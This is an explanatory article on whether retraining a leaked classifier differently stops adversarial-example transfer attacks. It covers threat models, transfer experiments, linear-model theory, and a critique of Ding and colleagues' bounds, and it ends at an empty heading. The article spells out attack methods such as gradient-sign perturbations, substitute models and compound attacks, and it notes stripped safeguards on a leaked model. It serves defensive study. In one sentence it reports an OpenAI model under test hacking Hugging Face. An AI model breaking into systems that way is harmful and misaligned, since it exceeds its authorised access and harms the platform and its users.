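# Model diversity as a defence after a leak: does a differently trained replacement stop attacks built on the old model?

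## What an attacker gains from a leaked model, and why a different replacement might help

Model diversity is a defence for machine-learning systems after an attacker has obtained a model's inner workings. The owner replaces the leaked model with one trained differently to do the same job, hoping that inputs made to fool the old model will not fool the new one. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though Google has used one form of the idea in Gmail. How much the defence helps depends on what the owner changes and on whether the attacker only reuses the leaked model or also trains new ones.

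### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might sort photographs of skin by type of lesion, or email attachments by file type. It combines the numbers that make up the input (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel) with a large set of its own numbers, called parameters, to compute a score for each class, then picks the class with the highest score. Training sets the parameters by starting from random values, called the initialisation, and adjusting them over many passes through labelled examples to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels.

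An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to show why such inputs exist and why anyone who knows the model's parameters can find them with little computation. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each of *n* pixels by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses between two classes by the score's sign. To lower the score, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative one. The score then falls by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights.

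Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, the weights are all about 0.01 in size, and ε is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The score falls by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1, which changes the classification of any picture that scored between 0 and 1. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.01. The hundredfold difference comes from knowing the signs of the weights, which a leaked parameter file contains.

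A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but nearly the same recipe works. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the picture x, θ is the model's parameters, y is the right label and J is the loss. The calculation uses the same routine as training and takes one pass. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25, which left the digits easy for people to read. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong.

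Later methods repeat the step many times and seldom fail. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) ran three of them against image classifiers and fooled the classifiers 97.2% of the time on average. These are white-box attacks, meaning they are computed with full access to the model's parameters. Shan and colleagues judged that no existing defence protected deployed models sufficiently against such attacks.

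### Why retiring the leaked model is not enough

Even after the owner switches off the leaked model, an attacker who has its parameters can use them to compute adversarial examples and send these to the replacement. This is called a transfer attack. Among inputs that fool the old model, the transfer rate is the share that also fool the replacement.

The linear classifier shows why the rate can be high. Suppose a quarter of the replacement's weights have the opposite sign from the leaked model's. The old attack then lowers the score by 0.5 instead of 1, which is still enough to cause errors on many pictures. It would stop lowering the score only if the signs agreed no more than half the time, which is unlikely for two models that are both accurate on the same task. Goodfellow and colleagues made essentially the same argument, that training for one task leads different models to similar functions,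 so a direction that harms one tends to harm the others. They trained twelve networks on MNIST, each from a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and let the twelve decide jointly. The combined networks misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples computed against all twelve and 87.9% of those computed against just one.

Training on different data did not stop attacks from transferring either. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) split the MNIST set of handwritten digits into five separate parts and trained a model on each. Attacks transferred more than 94% of the time between logistic regression models, the simplest kind, and at least 49% of the time between neural networks. Transfer between different kinds of model varied widely. A neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered digits, depending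 on which model they were made to fool, while a decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%. Replacing a leaked model with a different kind can therefore reduce transfer considerably, but the owner cannot count on it.

MNIST is an easy task and these are old models. Shan and colleagues ran a test closer to an actual leak. They computed attacks on leaked versions of larger image classifiers and tried them on the next version. Before they added a filter to catch the attacks, the attacks worked 86.6% of the time on average, even though each version was trained on its own hidden data (secret extra examples unrelated to the task).

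An owner cannot test a model against every possible attack before deployment. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) cite earlier work in which adversarial examples that transfer between models filled a connected region of about 25 dimensions, and they consider a full search of such regions infeasible. They propose testing a model with attacks built on at least one similar and one dissimilar model, which gives an estimate of the risk but does not guarantee that the model is safe.

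### What the attacker has, and what stays secret

Any claim about a replacement depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and do. Shan and colleagues assume the attacker has the parameters of every leaked version, the details of any filter that leaked with them, and about 10% of the original training data. The attacker does not have the replacement's parameters or the rest of the data, which the owner moves to an offline server. The attacker can send the replacement a limited number of queries and sees only the label it returns.

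Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, assume a better-equipped attacker who knows the full training procedure, has similar data and has the resources to train many models. Only the random choices and any deliberate secrets remain hidden. This is the more demanding test because it allows an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. The attacker can train substitutes for the replacement model and compute inputs that fool all of them at once.

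Leaks can also recur. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who has collected every version so far and computes a single "compound attack" jointly on all of them. They include a cautious attacker who sends an input only if it fools every leaked version. The owner has to notice each leak, which Ding and colleagues think is reasonable to expect, given intrusion detection and the possibility of tracing harmful errors back to a compromised model. If nobody notices a leak, the white-box attack stays at full strength even if a replacement is ready.

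The limit on queries matters more than it may seem, because queries let an attacker raise the transfer rate by working to imitate the target. Without them, the attacker relies somewhat on luck, according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). The queries need not be realistic inputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) notes that an attacker can choose them to find exactly where the boundary between two classes lies. Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 queries to build substitutes for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and their attacks fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

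Papernot and colleagues worked without a leaked model, and the most a replacement can do is put an attacker back in that position. Ding and colleagues accordingly aim for each new version to resist attack as though no other had ever been deployed. A replacement that achieves this removes the advantage the attacker gained from the leak, but it may still be easy to fool.

### What an owner can change

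The obvious remedy is to train a replacement on new data, but collecting that data is not feasible for some tasks. Shan and colleagues point out that one public collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images took 20 years to assemble. Researchers are therefore interested in ways to change the model while keeping the original training data.

| What the owner changes | How an attacker could imitate it |
|---|---|
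| Initialisation | Train substitutes from many other seeds |
| Batch order (the sequence in which training shows the examples) | The same: other seeds give other orders |
| Architecture (the network's layout) | Train substitutes with several layouts; few perform well on a hard task |
| Hidden data | Add other unrelated data by the same method, without knowing the owner's choice |
| Input processing (for example, which part of a file the model reads) | Train on many possible settings, and use queries to narrow them down |
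| Secret key (a short secret value that alters the model or its input) | Train with other keys; trying every key is impossible |

A secret helps only to the extent that changing it also changes which inputs fool the model, so secrecy alone does not separate the useful rows from the others. A seed can be as secret and as hard to guess as a key, but the attacker does not need to guess it if models from different seeds share most of their weaknesses. In that case, an input that fools fifty of them will probably fool the fifty-first. Ding and colleagues expect little from a new initialisation or batch order because training on the same data tends to produce similar models. Nasr and colleagues found that, in the Gmail classifier, an attacker with enough substitutes could largely overcome new seeds and altered input processing, while scrambling the input with a secret key held up far better.

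### The comparison with ordinary software

Software security has long relied on secrets that are easy to replace. Address space layout randomisation, a standard feature of operating systems, loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit written for one set of addresses fails on another. Every copy still contains the bug, but the addresses depend on a random number that takes almost no computation to redraw. Nasr and colleagues cite the technique as a precedent for keeping a small secret in a classifier.

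Retraining a classifier on the same data looks more like asking a second programmer to write the same program, which has a less encouraging record. In a 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a missile-defence program from the same specification, then ran a million random tests. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two tests, and about half of all the faults involved more than one program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with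 48 programs written by AI agents and counted 429 joint failures against an expected 115. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But those tests were random, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for shared failures, and a replacement model has no other versions to outvote it.

### How parameters get out

The best-documented cases involve publication or people who already had access. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, someone posted the parameters on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a compressed version of a model belonging to the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. Owners also publish parameters themselves and keep using them. Nasr and colleagues found that Gmail's file classifier ran on the same parameters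 that Google had released as open source.

Companies that host models also get broken into. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November an intruder at the hosting company Prime Intellect replaced a DeepSeek model with an altered copy for 53 hours. The copy was made from publicly available parameters, so there was no secret model to steal, but the intruder had gained enough control over a live service to change what it ran. Confirmed cases of outsiders breaking in and stealing a proprietary model are much rarer, though a company that suffered one would have reasons not to disclose it.

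The largest publicly known campaigns copy models without taking their parameters. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US security agencies, six China-based firms used queries on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. This is not a leak in the sense used here, but it casts some doubt on threat models in which the attacker can send only a few queries.

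### What a replacement cannot repair

If a thief wants to use the model itself, the owner's choice of replacement makes no difference, because the stolen copy keeps working on the thief's machines. The thief can retrain it or strip out its safeguards. Someone had done much the same with the public parameters behind the Prime Intellect swap, and the altered model refused almost nothing.

A replacement also does not protect the old model's training data. A model's parameters can retain traces of individual training examples, and anyone who has the parameters can search for those traces offline, with no limit on queries. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a leak also threatens privacy, but set that aside to concentrate on adversarial examples. For a hospital whose classifier was trained on patients' images, the loss of privacy may be worse than the adversarial attacks, and training a second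 model on the same images would not undo it.

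## Theory: why a new seed often changes nothing in a linear model

Training a linear classifier from another initialisation, or with the examples in another order, usually produces the same classifier. Every attack on the leaked model then works equally well on the replacement. Researchers can often prove this for linear classifiers, whereas for deep networks they have to measure the effect of a new seed by experiment. There are exceptions, but in the simplest one an attacker can get round the difference by training more models.

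### One best boundary

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the training examples of both classes. Write xᵢ for a training example, yᵢ for its label (+1 or −1), w for the list of weights and b for a constant added to the score. If some straight boundary separates the two classes without error, the "hard-margin" SVM is the solution of this problem:

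minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

Here w · x is the weighted sum of the input numbers, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The constraints require every example to be on the correct side of the boundary, with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. An example's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by ‖w‖, so a shorter w gives a wider margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples.

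Only one w solves the problem. Suppose two different vectors did. Both would be as short as possible, so they would have the same length. Their average would also satisfy every constraint, because two scores of at least 1 have an average of at least 1. But the average of two different vectors of equal length is shorter than either. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, while their average, (4, 2), has length 4.47. So neither could have been the shortest. Once w is fixed, so is b, because the boundary must lie midway between the nearest examples of the two classes. Burges and Crisp, in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, derive this from a general rule that a strictly convex function (roughly, one that curves upwards in every direction) has only one minimum under constraints of this kind. A new seed or batch order can change the route a solver takes to that minimum and the time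 it needs, but not the result.

In practice the two classes usually overlap, so engineers use a soft-margin SVM, which tolerates violations of the constraints but adds a penalty of C per unit of violation. Burges and Crisp proved that all solutions of this version still share the same w. Only b can vary, and only in unusual cases. In their example, the training set has two points on a line, at 1 and −1, with opposite labels. If C is ¼, the weight is always ½, but b can take any value from −½ to ½, so the boundary can lie anywhere between the two points. Two runs of a solver could therefore return different boundaries. With more than one input feature, these boundaries would be parallel, so an attacker would push an input in the same direction as before and might only have to push it further.

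Ding and colleagues expect little from new seeds, partly because of the SVM result. They write that initialisation and batch order have "no impact on the trained model" for linear SVMs. They may also be right to expect little from new seeds in deep networks, but the proof does not cover those, because it needs a training problem with a single minimum. Burges and Crisp point out that training a neural network can end in different local minima.

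### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the same kind of score but a smoother loss, log(1 + exp(−y w · x)), which falls towards zero as an example moves further onto the correct side. Engineers often add a regularisation penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to keep the weights small. The loss is convex and the penalty is strictly convex, so their sum is strictly convex and has a single minimum. Any solver that reaches this minimum returns the same weights, whatever its seed.

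Without the penalty, and with classes that a straight boundary can separate, there is no minimum to reach. Doubling the weights of a classifier that gets every training example right always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow for as long as training continues. Their direction still settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough step turns the weights towards the hard-margin SVM solution from any starting point:

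w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here t is the number of steps, ŵ is the SVM solution, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets. The weights turn towards ŵ because an example's pull on them shrinks exponentially with its score. An example that scores 10 has about 150 times the pull of one that scores 15, so eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and these define the SVM. The initial weights' contribution stays the same size while the total grows, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero.

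The proof covers classifiers without the constant b. An engineer can restore b by adding an extra input that always equals 1, but training then includes b in the weight vector it keeps short. Training therefore converges to a slightly different boundary from the standard SVM's, but it is still the same boundary for every seed.

Convergence is very slow because the SVM term grows only as log t. Halving the remaining difference in direction roughly squares the number of steps needed, for example from a thousand to a million. If the owner stops training early, two models can therefore still differ somewhat because of their seeds.

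Batch order makes no difference in the limit either. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Srebro and Soudry, 2018) proves the same convergence for training that updates the weights on a few examples at a time. The result holds for almost all separable data sets if the step size is small enough. It holds even if an adversary chooses the order of the examples, as long as each pass covers every example once.

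Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can change the result. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the step for each weight separately. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), it also converges to a maximum-margin classifier, but with the size of w measured by its largest single weight instead of its length. With a single training example at (2, 1), gradient descent converges to the direction (2, 1) and Adam to (1, 1), about 18 degrees away. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives data sets on which Adam reaches the ordinary SVM direction if it processes one example at a time, but not if it processes them all together. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found that the final direction for AdaGrad, a related optimiser, depends on the starting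 conditions. An owner could therefore get a different linear model by switching optimisers, but only a few are in common use and an attacker can try them all.

### How much of an attack carries over

The effect of a difference in direction on an attack follows from a short calculation. Let w₁ be the leaked model's weights and w₂ the replacement's. To lower the leaked model's score as much as possible with a change of length *e*, the attacker moves the input straight against w₁, by −*e*w₁/‖w₁‖. The replacement's score then changes by

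w₂ · (−*e*w₁/‖w₁‖) = −*e* ‖w₂‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. If the input lies at distance *d* from the replacement's boundary, the attacker needs a change of length *d*/cos θ to cross it. When a new seed leaves the direction unchanged, cos θ is 1 and the attack keeps its full strength. At the 18 degrees between Adam and gradient descent in the example above, the attacker needs a change about 5% longer. At 60 degrees the change has to be twice as long, and at 90 degrees no length is enough. Beyond that, the attack pushes the input further onto the correct side.

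The attack in the previous section limited the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change, so its success against the new model depended on the share of weights with matching signs rather than on the angle.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a version of the formula for a whole data set. If an attacker moves every example against the best linear model, any other linear model's margin on each example falls by *e*‖w‖ cos θ. With an exponential loss and weights of length 1, the attack multiplies the loss by exp(*e* cos θ). For *e* = 1, the factor is 2.72 for a model pointing the same way, 1.65 for one at 60 degrees, and 1 (no change) for one at a right angle. They warn that a collection of models with parallel boundaries probably offers no protection, because they all point the same way.

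### When the starting point survives

Least-squares regression is an exception to the rule that seeds do not matter. It trains a linear model to output the label itself, using the loss (w · x − y)². If there are fewer training examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights.

Gunasekar and colleagues explain why gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point, regardless of the step size or the choice of batches. Each update is a sum of multiples of training examples, so training can move the weights only in directions that the examples span. Any part of the initial weights outside those directions stays unchanged. For example, the weight on a pixel that is black in every training picture keeps its random initial value.

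The smallest case has one training example, (1, 0), with label 1. The loss is (w₁ − 1)², where w₁ is now the first of two weights, so training moves that weight to 1 and leaves the other at its starting value. Training from weights (0, 1) ends at (1, 1), and training from (0, −1) ends at (1, −1). Both models give the example a score of 1, but their weight vectors are at right angles.

Suppose the owner classifies inputs by the sign of the score, and the model with weights (1, 1) leaks. The smallest change to the input that brings this model's score to zero is subtracting (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. The replacement, with weights (1, −1), gives the altered input (0.5, −0.5) a score of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same score it gave the original input.

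An attacker who knows how the owner trains can do better by averaging the weights of models trained from many seeds, which cancels the random part and leaves (1, 0). Subtracting (1, 0) from the input gives (0, 0), where both models score zero, as does every other model that training could have produced from a start of the form (0, *s*). A slightly larger change in the same direction makes them all wrong. The change has length 1 instead of 0.71, so the new seed forces the attacker to make a 41% longer change and do some extra training. An attacker who has the training data can get (1, 0) directly from a single run initialised at zero.

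The same holds with more examples and more weights. Every trained model is the sum of a part w\* that the data determine and a part u, at right angles to w\*, left over from the seed. An attack along w\* lowers the score of every such model by the same amount. On a training example, it needs a change √(1 + ‖u‖²/‖w\*‖²) times as long as a white-box attack on one known model. An owner could increase this ratio by starting from larger random weights, but u also adds noise to the score of any new input that differs from the training examples in directions the data don't constrain, so more protection of this kind tends to reduce accuracy.

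*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats w\*, the shortest exact fit, as the counterpart in regression of the maximum-margin classifier. In logistic regression, however, the leftover part shrinks relative to the rest of the weights. The two models, trained with the logistic loss on the same single example from the same two starts, have weights of about (6.9, 1) and (6.9, −1) after 1,000 steps of size 1. The cosine of the angle between these weights is 0.96, so nearly all of an attack carries over. After a million steps, the cosine is 0.99.

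### Choosing a slightly worse model on purpose

Even when there is a unique best model, the owner can deploy a different one, and many others may be almost as accurate. Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for all the models within a small tolerance of the best. In least-squares regression, this set is an ellipsoid around the best weights, long in the directions where the data vary little and short where they vary a lot. The example with one data point is the extreme case, because the data do not vary at all in the second direction and so the second weight can take any value.

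Hsu and colleagues propose that, after an attack, the owner switch to another near-best model from this set that behaves differently, which requires no retraining. Their main experiment used small decision trees, which classify by a short series of yes-or-no questions, on six data sets of personal and financial records, including some for predicting loan default and re-arrest. They listed every tree whose objective (error rate plus a penalty for size) came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the best, which gave between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees per data set on average. They then altered inputs to fool the best tree and tried the same inputs on all the others.

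Trees that disagreed more often with the best tree on ordinary data tended to do better on the altered inputs. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on four of the six data sets and positive but weaker on the other two, perhaps because their trees varied less. These conditions favour the defence, since outcomes such as re-arrest are hard to predict, which leaves near-best models plenty of room to disagree. More accurate models have less room, since two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of ordinary inputs.

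Hsu and colleagues also tested ten image classifiers that shared most of their parameters, using photographs of animals. The classifiers were 97% accurate on unaltered photographs. An attack cut the accuracy of the classifier it targeted to 44%, and the other nine averaged 62% on the same altered photographs. Switching classifiers therefore recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, although Hsu and colleagues describe the result as poor transfer.

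In a smaller test, Hsu and colleagues ran compound attacks on up to ten deliberately dissimilar trees. The attacks became less effective as the number of trees grew, because the trees had fewer weaknesses in common. But the test measured accuracy only on the trees under attack, so it does not show how a new tree from the same set would fare. Search time also grows exponentially with the number of trees, which limits attackers for now, though Hsu and colleagues do not claim that diversity protects against every adaptive attack.

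They also found that when they altered 6% of a data set and listed the near-best trees again, more than 80% of the original trees were still on the list. They present this stability as an advantage, since an owner need not recompute the list after every small change in the data. But it also means that an attacker with nearly all of the training data could list most of the owner's possible replacements and look for inputs that fool many of them, even without knowing which one the owner chose.

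Diversity also reduces privacy. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and used an existing attack to reconstruct those records from the trees alone. The reconstruction was more accurate when the attack had more trees, and dissimilar trees helped it more than similar ones because each dissimilar tree adds new information about the data. As an example, they set a limit that the reconstruction error could fall no more than 35% below a baseline. Releasing more than two trees broke this limit on the re-arrest data, while releasing 120 trees stayed within it on the diabetes data.

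They advise organisations to keep diverse models internally but disclose few of them. For an owner who expects leaks, every stolen model counts as a disclosure, so a series of very different replacements could gradually reveal the training data. Storing the spare models on the server that runs the current one would be worse, because one breach could expose them all.

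## Theory: how one hidden data point moves the boundary

Since a new seed or batch order leaves a linear SVM unchanged, an owner who wants a different model has to change the training data. Ding and colleagues analysed the smallest such change, adding one secret example to one class. In their two-dimensional model, a single point can set the whole boundary, and two well-placed points can give two classifiers with almost no successful attacks in common. They also derived low limits on transfer for longer sequences of versions, but those limits depend heavily on their measure of transfer, and a simple attack gets round them.

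### The attackable region

Inputs are points (x, y) on a plane, with a limit on how far y can be from zero. The SVM sorts them into class + and class −, and the attacker wants it to classify inputs that belong to − as +. In content moderation, for example, − could be prohibited images and + acceptable ones. The training examples fill two discs of radius 1, centred at (c, 0) for + and (−c, 0) for −.

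In the true classes, points with x ≥ δ belong to + and points with x ≤ −δ belong to −, where δ is much smaller than c. In the thin strip between them the classes swap sides, so points from 0 to δ belong to − and points from −δ to 0 belong to +. Many straight boundaries separate the training discs perfectly, but none classifies every point correctly.

Ding and colleagues define a model's attackable region, AR, as all the points that belong to − but that the model classifies as +. Every successful attack has to end there, however much the attacker changes the input. Transfer from a leaked model to its replacement is then a ratio of areas:

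transfer = area of (AR₁ ∩ AR₂) / area of AR₁

For a compound attack, the combined region of all the leaked versions replaces AR₁. The ratio would be an attacker's success rate if the attacker picked points at random from the leaked region.

### One point can fix the boundary

*A Comparison of the Triangle Algorithm and SMO* (2016) describes the SVM boundary geometrically. Each class has a convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around its examples. The boundary cuts the shortest line between the two hulls in half, at a right angle. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position, so one new example can affect it more than thousands of old ones if it lies on the side facing the other class.

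With c = 100 and no hidden data, the shortest line between the hulls runs from (−99, 0) to (99, 0), and the boundary is the vertical line x = 0. If the owner adds a hidden + example at (50, 0), the + hull extends to that point and the boundary moves to x = −24.5. A hidden point above or below the axis also tilts the boundary. A point at (50, −30) produces a line with slope 5 that crosses the axis at x = −21.5, and a point at (50, 30) produces the mirror image, with slope −5.

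In the general case (Theorem V.1), a hidden + point determines the boundary whenever it is within the height limit and |x| < c − 1. Such a point lies to the left of the whole + disc, so it always brings the + hull closer to the − disc.

### Two versions with no attacks in common

Theorem V.4 shows that transfer falls to zero if the two models' boundaries have slopes of opposite sign and cross at a point with x > δ. The model with the upward-sloping boundary classifies everything below its line as +, and the model with the downward-sloping boundary classifies everything above its line as +. To the left of the crossing, the upward line is the lower of the two, so no point can be both below the upward line and above the downward one. All points that truly belong to − lie to the left of δ, and therefore to the left of the crossing, so the two models can't both misclassify the same − point.

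A hidden point below the axis gives the boundary an upward slope, and one above it gives a downward slope. If the owner places two points at random, both fall on the same side half the time, and Ding and colleagues expect high transfer in that case. Transfer can also be high when the points are on opposite sides. For example, the points (50, −30) and (50, 30) give boundaries that cross at x = −21.5, far to the left of δ, and 86% of the first model's attackable region lies inside the second's. On a plane, if the first two hidden points are on opposite sides of the axis, a third point off the axis must share a side with one of them.

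### Bounds for a longer sequence

According to Theorem V.6, a greedy search can keep compound transfer across N versions below a limit that rises with N. The search picks each new version to do as well as possible against those already leaked.

The proof constructs such a sequence. In the worked example, c is 100, y runs from −30 to 30, δ is 0.1 and the slope is 7. Version 1 has the boundary y = 7(x − 0.1) and version 2 has its mirror image, y = −7(x − 0.1). Version 3 lowers version 1's boundary by a shift *s*, version 4 mirrors version 3, and later pairs shift further, up to a maximum of 12. Ding and colleagues divide this maximum evenly among the later pairs, which requires knowing the number of versions in advance, although they say the strategy doesn't need this.

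For a boundary y = kx − b, with height limit H, the attackable region is a triangle plus a narrow trapezoid:

area = (H − kδ − b)² / 2k + δ(H − b + kδ/2)

Version 1 has b = 0.7, so its region has an area of 28.6²/14 + 0.1 × 29.65 = 61.39. Version 2's region has the same area and does not overlap version 1's, so together they cover 122.78. With a shift of 12, version 3 has b = 12.7 and an area of 21.45. Version 3's region lies entirely inside version 1's, so the compound transfer is 21.45/122.78, or 0.17. Longer sequences must start with a smaller shift, which leaves version 3 with a larger region.

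| Versions in the sequence | Shift of version 3 | Attackable area of version 3 | Bound on compound transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none | 0 |
| 3–4 | 12 | 21.4 | 0.17 |
| 5–6 | 6 | 38.8 | 0.32 |
| 7–8 | 4 | 45.8 | 0.37 |
| 9–10 | 3 | 49.5 | 0.40 |

These are the figures in Ding and colleagues' appendix, and the area formula gives the same values. Their main text lists 0.37 for six versions and 0.40 for eight, but those are the values for eight and ten versions.

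### Later versions are stricter, not separate

From the third version on, each boundary is a shifted parallel copy of an earlier one, and each attackable region lies entirely inside an earlier region. Moving the boundary towards class + makes version 3 stricter than version 1 but does not give it different weaknesses, since every input that fools version 3 also fools version 1.

An attacker can exploit this without knowing the shift. The point (−1, −29) has true class − and lies deep inside version 1's attackable region. In all the sequences above, every odd-numbered version misclassifies this point, and every even-numbered version misclassifies (−1, 29). An attacker who tries both points will therefore get past any of these versions.

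The shift is also small compared with the distance an attack has to cover. From the centre of the − disc, the nearest point on version 1's boundary is 99.1 units away. After the largest shift it is 100.8 units away, so an attack less than 2% longer crosses both boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in neural networks trained on handwritten digits. In the direction of an attack, a network's own boundary was 1.64 units from the input on average, while the boundaries of two networks were only 0.32 apart. When they hardened the target with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, the gap grew to 0.63. Their attacks, at 5 units, could still cross both boundaries.

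Hardening can make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared image classifiers with different architectures and found that attacks transferred poorly between ordinary ones but more readily between adversarially trained ones, which had become sensitive to the same parts of the input.

The low bounds come partly from the definition of compound transfer. When the shift is 12, about 35% of version 1's attackable region also fools version 3. Compound transfer is half that because its denominator includes version 2's region, which doesn't overlap version 3's. If versions 1 to 4 have all leaked and the owner puts version 3 back into service, the attacker has an exact copy of the deployed model and can fool it at will. Yet compound transfer is still 0.17, lower than the 0.32 for a new version in a six-version sequence.

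An owner could also lower the ratio by making the first two versions worse. The SVM trained without any hidden data has an attackable area of only 6. As the third version, it would have a compound transfer of about 0.05, well below any of the bounds after the second version. This value is low because the SVM makes few errors and because versions 1 and 2 are so easy to attack.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt that compound transfer stays low as leaks accumulate. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* considers an attacker who computes an input on several models and uses it on others from the same population. With a squared-error loss, the input's average loss across the population equals the loss of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. They conclude that attackers should use more, and more diverse, models, though they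 also find a trade-off between diversity and the strength of the attack on each model. Their experiments with 54 models support this advice. The result does not apply directly to an owner who picks each version to resist attacks on its predecessors, because those versions are not drawn at random from a population. Still, a series of diverse leaks gives an attacker the kind of collection that Yao and colleagues recommend.

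### What the tilt and the shift cost

Moving the boundary towards + also makes the model reject more inputs that belong to +, the class the owner is trying to protect. Version 1 wrongly rejects an area of 67, and a shift of 12 increases this to 130. The shift therefore removes 40 units of attackable region but adds 63 units of wrong rejections. The SVM without hidden data wrongly rejects an area of 6.

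The effect on accuracy depends on where real inputs fall. If acceptable inputs were spread evenly from the middle of the plane to the far edge of the + disc, the ordinary SVM would wrongly reject 0.1% of them, compared with 1.1% for version 1 and 2.2% for the shifted copy. If all inputs came from the two training discs, every version would classify them correctly. The loss of accuracy is therefore greatest for borderline inputs, which a content moderator might care about most.

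Tilting the boundary has a cost too, because the tilt is what creates most of the attackable region. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, prove a general version of this. They consider attacks that leave the input's true score unchanged, which means moving at right angles to the true weights. When the attacker can change the input by a total length of at most ε, such an attack exists if and only if

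ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w · x|

where w⊥ is the part of the model's weights at right angles to the true weights. A perfectly aligned model has no such part and no such attacks. The owner in Ding and colleagues' example makes versions differ by giving each one a w⊥ that the ordinary SVM lacks.

Even the zero transfer between versions 1 and 2 depends on where the true boundary lies. Their boundaries have slopes of 7 and −7, so they are only 16 degrees apart, although Ding and colleagues describe them as approximately orthogonal. An attacker who starts at the centre of the − disc and heads straight for version 1's boundary reaches it after 99.1 units, and would reach version 2's after 103.2. The second crossing does not count as an attack because it happens at x = 2.2, where the input truly belongs to +. Image attacks can usually change the input further before its true class changes, since a change that makes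 a network misclassify a picture can be much too small to alter what the picture shows.

### Boundaries that hidden + points cannot produce

The example itself is also flawed, because its boundaries fail the third of three conditions that Ding and colleagues set for a usable hidden point. An SVM boundary is equally far from both hulls. The − hull is the − disc, while the + hull contains both the + disc and the hidden point, so the + disc must be at least as far from the boundary as the − disc is. The boundary must therefore cross the axis at or to the left of x = 0, but the boundaries in the example cross at x = 0.1 and, after the largest shift, at x = 1.8. For the same reason, two boundaries made with hidden + points and with opposite slopes can never cross to the right of δ, as Theorem V.4 requires.

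This makes little practical difference for the first two versions. Hidden + points near (95, −28) and (95, 28) give the boundaries y = 7x and y = −7x, and transfer between them is about 0.1%. The owner can produce the shifted boundaries of the later versions only by labelling the hidden points − instead, which pushes the boundary the other way. The analysis therefore supports near-zero transfer for one replacement much better than the bounds for a long sequence.

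### More dimensions and more classes

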